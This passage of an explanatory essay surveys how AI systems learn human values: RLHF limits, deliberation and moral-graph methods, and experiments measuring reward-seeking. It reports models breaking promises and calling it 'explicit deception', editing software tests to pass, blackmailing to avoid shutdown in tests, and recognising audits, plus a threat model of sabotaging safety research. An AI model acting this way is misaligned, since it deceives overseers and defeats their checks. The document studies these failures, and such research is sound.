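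Engineers can fix this by giving the reward model access to the past, as in the double backflip example. Written accounts also help, because one page can describe a year of someone's conduct, and a rater can compare two such accounts in minutes. But the rater then depends on the writer, who may have left out the detail that mattered.

Many consequences also arrive too late for a rater to see. Advice to leave a job may look wise today and turn out badly in five years. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, describes a basic strategy that doesn't require raters to wait. People, perhaps with help from AI systems, evaluate actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, as a doctor judges a treatment before seeing its results. Christiano accepts that evaluating consequences is hard and that simple versions of the strategy may prove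 totally unworkable. He adds that many proposed fixes still rely on learning from expensive human evaluations, so RLHF would remain their starting point. This is a good reason to study the method, but it doesn't make raters better at predicting how advice will turn out.

People's values change over a lifetime more than their idea of a backflip does, but a set of comparisons stays fixed once the raters finish. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) calls it a static snapshot, which a model goes on optimising as its users and the world change. Developers can collect new comparisons, and some changes of mind are easy to deal with. For example, if someone stops wanting a medicine after learning that it doesn't work, a system can aim at what the person would want with better information.

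Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a deeper problem when neither the earlier nor the later preference is better informed. Someone may take up an art form in order to come to love it, or may stop wanting an education because it has never been available to them. Most people would respect the first change and regret the second. New comparisons would record both changes in the same way, so the system would also have to learn which changes of mind people accept. People could in principle be asked about this too, but their views may also change.

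Human judgments about familiar cases can also leave out what matters in new ones. Yudkowsky's example is Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw her life support. Suppose someone had labelled pictures of people in ancient Greece as alive or dead. Nobody then could keep breathing for years in Schiavo's condition, so the considerations that make her case hard would not have affected the labels. No learner could recover those considerations from them.

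However, a language model also learns from its training text, which includes centuries of argument about death, personhood and consent. People drew on those arguments when they first had to decide such cases, and the model could do the same. Alternatively, people could judge each new kind of case as it comes up, as raters did with Hopper's newest movements. Neither approach provides a right answer where people would need a long moral argument that they have not yet had.

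Finally, a chatbot can influence the people who judge it, unlike Hopper, the simulated robot trained to do a backflip. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a system trained to satisfy people's current preferences may change those preferences. For example, if it earns a reward of 3 for fulfilling an easy request and 1 for a hard one, it can earn more by persuading users to make easy requests. Their later judgments would then partly reflect the system's influence.

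Developers can partly guard against this by using raters who have had little contact with the system, and by having new raters judge old pairs to see whether standards have changed. If standards have changed, someone must still decide whether the system manipulated people or gave them good reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing systems with no preference between kinds of request, which would remove the incentive to steer users, but they say it is unclear how to do this at scale.

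### Mistakes that follow a pattern

All these replies assume that people's judgments are roughly right, so that more and better judgments bring a system closer to what people value. Yudkowsky attacked that assumption in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that human raters make systematic errors that can be described compactly, so a system that learns accurately from their feedback will learn a distorted version of what they want.

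Suppose raters make 1,000 comparisons and get 100 of them wrong. If the mistakes are random, no rule can predict them. The intended concept matches 900 of the choices, as many as any general rule can, and more comparisons make it easier to identify. Now suppose that in all 100 cases the worse answer sounded more expert. A reward model that learns to prefer the better answer, except when a worse one sounds more expert, matches all 1,000 choices, and even a million comparisons would only reinforce that exception.

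Raters do make such errors. For example, they approved of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp. Leike's experiment with small models as teachers gave mixed evidence on whether a learner copies these errors, and the results were least encouraging for predicting people's preferences.

Whether a network learns the intended concept or the raters' errors depends a lot on which is simpler, because a network trained on limited data tends to pick up simple patterns first. If the raters' mistakes are scattered over hundreds of unrelated quirks, the intended concept may well be the simplest explanation for most of their choices. This is why Yudkowsky's word "compactly" matters. The raters' liking for long answers supports him, because length is much simpler than quality. But researchers have a good chance of finding and correcting an error that can be described in a sentence, so the most dangerous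 errors would be those that are simple for a network to learn but hard for people to notice in themselves.

Researchers could also try to work out what people want by modelling their mistakes, but they can't tell from choices alone which ones are mistakes. In a common model of imperfect choice, the probability that someone picks option c is proportional to exp(β U(c)), where U(c) is how much they value c and β is how reliably they choose what they value. With two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged, so a person who wants to be healthy and usually chooses well is as likely to make any given choice as one who wants to be ill and usually chooses badly.

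The second explanation is implausible, but the choices alone can't rule it out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a preference for simpler explanations is not enough either, and suggest assuming that people use limited time and attention fairly sensibly. On that assumption, a decision made after long thought is better evidence of someone's values than a quick one. Rating projects usually collect quick decisions because they pay for each rater's time.

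### Preferences or the standards of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even when people make no mistakes. A preference only ranks two options. People base that ranking on reasons and on values such as honesty or health, which have much more content than the ranking does. A system that learns the ranking without the reasons has little basis for judging an unfamiliar option.

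People can't always rank options, either. One example in the paper is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. Someone may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good. If they were equal, a small bonus for moving would make moving the better choice, but for most people it would not. A reward function gives each option a number, so it has to rank one above the other or make them equal.

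Raters often apply a standard rather than report their own preferences. A rater who picks the better of two robot backflips is judging them as backflips, and may not care whether the robot flips at all. The paper calls these "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. Problems arise when developers treat them as evidence of something else. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a language model that produces copyrighted short stories. Their answers are good evidence that they would enjoy it, but little evidence about whether the model should produce the stories, since the copyright holders may deserve a veto.

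Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would therefore have an AI system learn the standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. For a general-purpose assistant, they sketch an ideal:

- It does not assume that it knows what a person wants, or that a preference in one setting carries over to another.
- When a choice is hard because the options can't be compared, it helps the person to understand them and leaves the decision to them.
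- It respects the person's deeper values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets those values develop without manipulating them.
- It respects other people, and may refuse to help harm them.

According to the paper, this proposal is partly a new description of existing practice, since raters who judge helpfulness and harmlessness already apply standards for an assistant. But it means developers shouldn't expect a reward model trained on one role's standards to be a guide to another role, let alone to what is good in general. The proposal also makes the learning problem smaller and more like the backflip, because people who can't define a good life may still recognise good assistance.

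An assistant still needs a fairly good grasp of values and manipulation if it has to respect someone's deeper values or avoid manipulating them. Raters can judge an AI system in a familiar role, such as teacher or nurse, by standards that people have argued over for generations, but they have no such standards for a role that no person has ever had.

### Learning from deliberation

If quick choices are poor evidence of what people value, researchers can ask people to think and talk first. In March 2023, Leike, in *A proposal for importing society's values*, suggested teaching a language model to imitate people who had done so. He had in mind questions such as how a chatbot should respond when someone asks about abortion. Reasonable people with the same information disagree about these, and technology companies mostly decide them alone. The proposal has four steps:

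1. Researchers collect questions that involve values, starting with difficult requests to chatbots.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on them. AI assistants gather facts for them, and they discuss the question with each other and try to reach a compromise or a decision. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shape their views.
3. A language model trains to imitate each participant's contributions, given that person's background.
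4. For a new question, copies of the model with different backgrounds hold a simulated deliberation, and a program combines their conclusions into an answer.

The model for this is the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a policy question and decide on it together. Leike wanted real mini-publics to keep making the important decisions. But a fairly representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and AI systems raise millions of smaller questions. He imagined a button beside each of ChatGPT's answers that a user could press to object to it, which would start a simulated deliberation that the user could read or even join.

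To test the simulation, researchers could ask participants how well the model represented them, or check whether it reached the same decisions as a real mini-public. Leike considered the second test closer to what matters, but also more expensive. He suggested several ways to combine the conclusions, including ranked voting and quadratic voting, which gives more influence to minorities who care strongly. In real elections, people might trade quadratic votes on the side, but the designers of a simulation can prevent that.

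Leike listed serious drawbacks. Most people would take no part, nobody would be accountable for a bad decision, and a democratic process can still produce bad decisions. Pretrained models also repeat harmful stereotypes, and in 2023 they were not good at simulating someone who changes their mind during a long discussion. Making the simulated people cleverer might help them decide better, but education tends to change people's values, so the simulations might no longer represent the people they were based on.

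Leike described the plan as a practical step towards coherent extrapolated volition, a long-standing proposal of Yudkowsky's. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* summarises this as what an idealised version of us would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were more the people we wished to be. Leike's more modest version would pick up a change in moral views only after real people had changed their minds and researchers had recorded new deliberations. Moral progress would be slow, but the system would not extrapolate beyond what people had said.

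The method would remove many of the errors that ignorance or haste causes in ordinary ratings. But it would copy any bias that remains after discussion, and the assistants that supply the facts could introduce new biases.

Leike mentioned an earlier experiment, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), as a first step. It trained a model to write statements that a group with differing opinions could accept. People preferred its statements over those of a model that was prompted but not fine-tuned more than 70 per cent of the time, and over the best human-written opinions more than 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent, so the statements depended on what each person had said. However, a statement that everyone can accept may still be vague or wrong.

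### The moral graph

Another approach is to ask people for the values behind their choices. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's idea that values are criteria that people use to make choices and that are not merely a means to something else. If you are picking a restaurant to catch up with a close friend, for example, wanting one quiet and intimate enough for a real conversation reflects something you value, but needing one that is open does not.

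In their method, a chatbot interviews each participant about what a model should consider when it answers a particular request. If the participant answers with a slogan, such as "Abortion is Murder", the chatbot asks about meaningful choices they have made and what they paid attention to when making them. It then writes a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. The same word can lead to different cards for different people. For one person, honesty means matching each claim to the strength of the evidence, while for another it means saying what feels true even when that is hard.

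The researchers then show participants two cards and ask which value is wiser in a given context. They define value A as wiser than value B for someone if that person no longer needs B after learning to choose by A. This may be because A captures what mattered about B, or because it balances B against something else. For example, one participant's value for a conversation about abortion was to encourage the person to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Another's was to help her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. Someone might judge a third value wiser than either if it showed when to do each.

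These judgments form the moral graph, in which each link records a context, a value and a wiser value. A model could use the graph to find the values people consider wisest for a given request. Klingefjord and colleagues chose this design over voting or averaging because values depend on context and people improve them as they learn. Averaging would discard that learning, as would the Borda count, which ordinary reward models approximate.

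A representative sample of 500 Americans tried the method on three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Among participants, 89.1 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own values were not judged the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had decided in advance who counted as an expert.

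This is encouraging evidence that people on opposite sides can accept the same process, which is rare on such a subject. But three requests are a small sample, and approval of the process does not show that the top values are wise. The chatbot also wrote the cards, and participants may have liked how well it put their views, since voters, like raters, often reward good phrasing.

The graph contains more detail than the principles people write for a model directly. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, members of the public proposed and voted on principles through Polis, an online platform for gathering opinions. The resulting constitution shared only about half its values with the one Anthropic had written for Claude, so who writes the principles matters a great deal. Klingefjord and colleagues object that many of the public's contributions, such as "The AI should be fun", are too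 vague to guide an answer, and that two people who vote for the same line may mean different things by it.

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether people can state and compare their values. They left training a model on the graph to future work, so they did not test whether a machine can learn those values. A trained model would also have to extend the graph to requests that no participant had discussed. To do that, it would need to learn what makes one value wiser than another, which participants had judged largely by intuition, comparing two cards at a time.

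## Whether a trained system acts on those values outside training

A language model could learn every link in the moral graph and correctly identify which of two values people consider wiser, yet still not act on those values. Its behavior during a task depends on which tendencies training has strengthened.

In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) borrows the term "cognitive pattern" for a computation inside a model that influences its actions. A cleaning robot might have one that moves its arm whenever its camera detects rubbish in the centre of the picture. Rewards for picking up rubbish can strengthen this pattern even if nothing in the robot represents tidiness.

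### Value, habit or grader-pleasing

Suppose developers reward a model for keeping its promises. The model may adopt honesty as one of its aims. It may instead learn a narrow habit that doesn't extend to other promises, such as not using a tool that a supervisor has forbidden. Or it may learn that its grader rewards honesty, and do whatever it expects that grader to reward. The grader can be an automatic test or a reward model trained on human comparisons.

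These outcomes lead to different behaviour when breaking a promise would help the model finish a task:

| Situation | Values honesty | Has a narrow habit | Pleases the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar promise, grader rewards honesty | keeps it | keeps it | keeps it |
| Unfamiliar promise, grader rewards honesty | keeps it | may break it | keeps it |
| Familiar promise, model believes the grader rewards finishing | keeps it | keeps it | breaks it |

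Familiar cases can't separate the three. An unfamiliar case can expose a habit, as moving the coin does in CoinRun, but a grader-pleasing model will infer what the grader rewards there too. To expose that model, researchers have to change the information about the grader that it acts on.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, call grader-pleasing "reward-seeking" and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their definition covers both a model that seeks approval as an end in itself and one that seeks it to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding retraining. These two kinds of model behave alike while a grader is present.

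Reading the reasoning that models write before they act would be a simpler test, since it sometimes mentions graders openly, but a model can also act on a belief about graders without writing it down. Anthropic reported that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

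### Teaching a model false beliefs

Researchers could also state the grader's preference in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues avoided this because a capable model may disbelieve an odd claim or recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and sided with the user. They changed the model's beliefs through further training instead:

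1. They described a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style of computer code and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
2. A language model turned each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and training manuals.
3. One copy of the model under test trained on these documents, and a second copy trained on documents with the two preferences swapped.
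4. Both copies did the same tasks, and the researchers compared their behaviour.

The preferences were about trivial choices, such as whether to put single or double quotation marks around text in a program. The documents described only what each authority wanted. They left out how any AI system had behaved because the model might simply have imitated that behaviour.

Giving two authorities conflicting preferences solved a problem that had made an earlier version of the test fail. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that a fictional EU law required a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. If documents describe only the grader's preference, a model whose goal is to serve users could likewise infer that users share that preference.

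The measure is a difference in log-odds:

gap = ln( p₁ / (1 − p₁) ) − ln( p₂ / (1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ is how often a behaviour occurs in the copy that learned the grader rewards it, and p₂ is how often it occurs in the copy that learned the reverse. A positive gap means the model does more of what it has learned the grader rewards. Log-odds are useful because a behaviour that already occurs 95 per cent of the time can rise by only 5 percentage points, however strongly the model responds.

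To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a different authority. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right authority every time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers pointed out that the original model had already favoured the grader and that training had worked least well on this version. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the size of any single gap hard to interpret. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is better evidence, because every version reads the same documents.

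### Promises that depended on the grader

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour grew over the run, whether the other authority was users, leadership or EU law. The gap changed little for pairs that did not include the grader, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

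The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one fictional world, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
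|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had already broken the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Learning that the leadership demanded honesty barely changed its behaviour when the grader rewarded finishing, but learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the deception. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

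In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled a value but didn't act on it. It noted that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure, then reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, made the promise and broke it. In its reasoning, it described this as "explicit deception". The researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the model reasoned this way.

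Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained two models with rewards for passing software tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. On a choice of coding style unrelated to cheating, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training had apparently taught these models something more general than how to edit them.

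The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run, mostly on short programming tasks. The rise was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of tasks. The run did not include the safety training that a released model receives. It also used rewards for outcomes, so it can't show whether a reward model fitted to human comparisons has the same effect. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a chatbot trained on human feedback might be most sensitive to its grader in conversation, which they did not test.

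The effect also failed to appear when vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. This may mean that Olmo's training did not encourage reward-seeking. But Højmark and colleagues, who needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, had warned that a negative result on a new model could instead mean that the test needs adjusting.

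### Which traits spread during training

If training can give a model a value, a habit or a tendency to please its grader, developers need to know what favours each. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood set out a mathematical framework, trait selection decomposition, for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and training set-ups.

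*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple version of such a calculation, inspired by population genetics. The training program samples a group of answers to each prompt and measures how far each answer's reward lies above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. This is the answer's advantage. In one batch, the weight of a behaviour grows by:

Δθ = κη × π × Ā

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, Ā is their average advantage, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. If these answers score g standard deviations higher than the alternatives, Ā is g(1 − π), because they also raise the average they are measured against.

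Suppose g is 1. A behaviour that appears in half of all answers gets a push of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, in units of κη. A behaviour that appears in one in a hundred answers gets a push of only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01. Even if the rare behaviour earned three times as much extra reward, its push would be about 0.03. Training therefore strongly favours what the model already does fairly often. The same product of frequency and extra reward kept Shang and colleagues' policy on mediocre answers. The Beam developers found that frequency and extra reward together predicted changes in behaviour better than initial frequency alone.

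Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect that depends on what a model has learned before reinforcement learning starts. If honest behaviour is already common at that point and receives as much reward as the alternatives, it has an advantage over them.

The framework by van der Weij and colleagues predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training tasks favour strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, spread evenly across different kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind gets 1,000 chances to earn reward if there are ten kinds, but only ten chances if there are 1,000. A strategy that helps with every kind gets 10,000 chances either way. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it starts out very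 rare, provided the training is varied enough.

But honesty is also a general strategy if graders usually reward it. More variety in training should weaken narrow habits without determining whether the model learns to be honest or to please the grader. That depends on the tasks where the grader rewards something its designers did not intend, because those are the only tasks where pleasing the grader gets more reward than honesty. Careful grading therefore removes an incentive to please the grader, though it can't remove a tendency the model already has.

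The calculation also requires measuring how common a trait is. This is easy for apologies or bullet points, but grader-pleasing looks just like honesty in most of a model's answers, so developers would need something like the false-belief test to measure how common it is.

### Advice, stories and direct practice

Developers can also choose training material to teach a value rather than a habit. One example is Anthropic's work on "agentic misalignment". Tests for this problem give a model acting on its own a reason to do harm, such as blackmailing someone to avoid being shut down. According to *Alignment is not solved*, Anthropic added examples to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning and machine-made data for reward models. The misbehaviour fell to essentially zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there in later models.

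A score of zero could mean that the models had learned not to harm people, or only that they had learned how to behave in such tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), by Jon Kutasov and colleagues, used older Claude models to examine what makes the training carry over to other situations. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, as would be expected if the models had learned only a narrow habit.

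Less direct training carried over better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. Højmark and colleagues had kept material of that kind out of their documents to prevent imitation.

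This is the most direct evidence that teaching a model about values can change what it does. The training cases and the test cases had so little in common that a narrow habit is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is weaker against the possibility that the model was trying to please its graders. A model trained on thousands of pages of ethical advice may also have learned what its graders are likely to reward, and would then behave well in any test it recognised. Changing its beliefs about the grader would help to distinguish grader-pleasing from acting on the values.

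OpenAI has had similar success with reinforcement learning that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and acceptance of correction in realistic scenarios. The model improved on several other tests of alignment. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with open models and their own training data. A 20-billion-parameter model, gpt-oss-20b, improved on subjects outside its training and became harder to talk into playing a harmful character. Its training took 100 steps, each with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts, or 51,200 answers in total. Other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models had less room to improve.

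Trained values may still fail to carry over more often than they succeed. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in a statement of priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change it only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which also found that the obvious method of training on cases like the test did not carry over. But Lindsey's statement came from the same company seven months later, so the better methods had evidently not solved the problem.

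### Values written in prose

Both companies now describe the character they want at length and in ordinary language. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company's announcement, lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The spec keeps firm limits and human oversight, and a model should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, arguing that more capable models need judgement for situations that no instruction covers.

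Like the shorter principles in *Constitutional AI*, these texts rely on concepts that the model has already learned, so they don't have to define what people can only recognise. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks that models also inherit many humanlike motivations from pretraining. If so, the text can strengthen an existing motivation, and the reasons it gives can help the model apply that motivation to new cases.

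A model can train on such a text directly, or on documents that discuss it, as it does in pretraining. Developers can also use the text to write examples and stories for the model to imitate, or give it to a judging model that compares answers, as in *Constitutional AI*.

Reading about values may not be enough to make a model act on them. The late o3 checkpoint could recall from its documents that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, but it still broke its promise. The Claude models that read about their constitution behaved better. It is hard to say why because the two experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that the o3 documents described what someone else wanted and also offered a competing reward. A text about a model's own character, without a competing reward, is easier for the model to act on, though its effect could weaken once later training rewards something else.

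Human comparisons still supply what the written list of values leaves open. "Human agency" and "harm minimisation" conflict when someone asks for help with a risky plan, and the list doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other. People can compare two answers to the request and show which balance they prefer. They can also check whether the model's idea of care matches theirs. But comparisons can't determine the model's reason for giving the preferred answer, because a rater's choice rewards honesty and trying to please the grader equally whenever both lead to the same words.

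### Increasingly solvable, or not yet tested

Two senior researchers at Anthropic have drawn different conclusions from this record. In January 2026, Leike thought alignment increasingly looked solvable. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment stress-testing team, argued in November 2025 that the hard part of alignment had not yet begun.

In early 2025, Leike was worried by how often the first models to receive a lot of reinforcement learning, including o1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, lied or cheated on tests, and he wrote an internal memo about it. By his own account, the memo did not age well. Anthropic's best overall measure is an automated audit, in which one AI system puts a model into tempting situations and another judges what it does. By this measure, Claude models and models from OpenAI and Google became much better aligned between May and November 2025. Leike thought the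 most important lesson was that simple interventions worked.

Hubinger agreed that current models were mostly well aligned, but argued that researchers had met only the easy versions of the problem. The misaligned models found so far were easy to catch because they wrote down their bad intentions and behaved in exaggerated ways, such as blackmail. More capable models might hide their aims better. Developers had also done little training on long-term goals in the real world. Training a model to run a business for profit, for example, rewards it for gathering resources and influence and for staying in operation. Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from each of these routes below 50 per cent, but saw little evidence against them.

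The o3 experiment gives some support to both sides. It shows that a model can behave honestly to satisfy its grader, and such a model would also do well in any audit it recognised. In Leike's favour, the experiment used checkpoints of a model he had already listed among the worrying ones, without the safety training that later models received. He also partly answered the concern that models recognise audits. Anthropic had looked inside Claude Opus 4.5 for signs that it recognised tests, and had removed a set of training data that encouraged this. The final model recognised tests less often and misbehaved less. That is hard to explain if it behaved well only because it knew it was being tested, though this argument depends on how reliably researchers can detect such recognition.

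Leike did not dispute that the hardest problem is unsolved, and he described work on models that are not yet superhuman as alignment "on easy mode". He argued that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. People can still read and understand work at that level, and the model can then work on the harder problem of aligning a superhuman system.

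Hubinger supported this plan but thought it created a new risk. A misaligned model that does safety research could sabotage it, for instance by reversing the sign of an experimental result, which takes little visible reasoning. It could then train its successor to share its aims and never need to seize power itself. A reader of Leike's essay added that science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Having models replicate important findings many times, as Leike suggested, would catch random errors but miss those the copies have in common.

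Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, gave a more optimistic answer. He argued that each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, so a well-aligned model can supervise the next, and developers can learn from failures. Hubinger replied that progress is exponential, so the step from one model to the next keeps getting larger. Whether the steps are growing depends on how capability is measured. The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially, but their ratings in head-to-head comparisons have risen roughly linearly, and neither scale measures how hard it is for one model to supervise the next.

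Even small steps eventually lead to situations that developers can't test in advance. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) aims for motivations that keep a system from turning against people even when it could succeed. He would first make sure that the system follows instructions where failure is safe. Developers can test that directly, but they can't give a system a real chance to escape human control to see whether it would.
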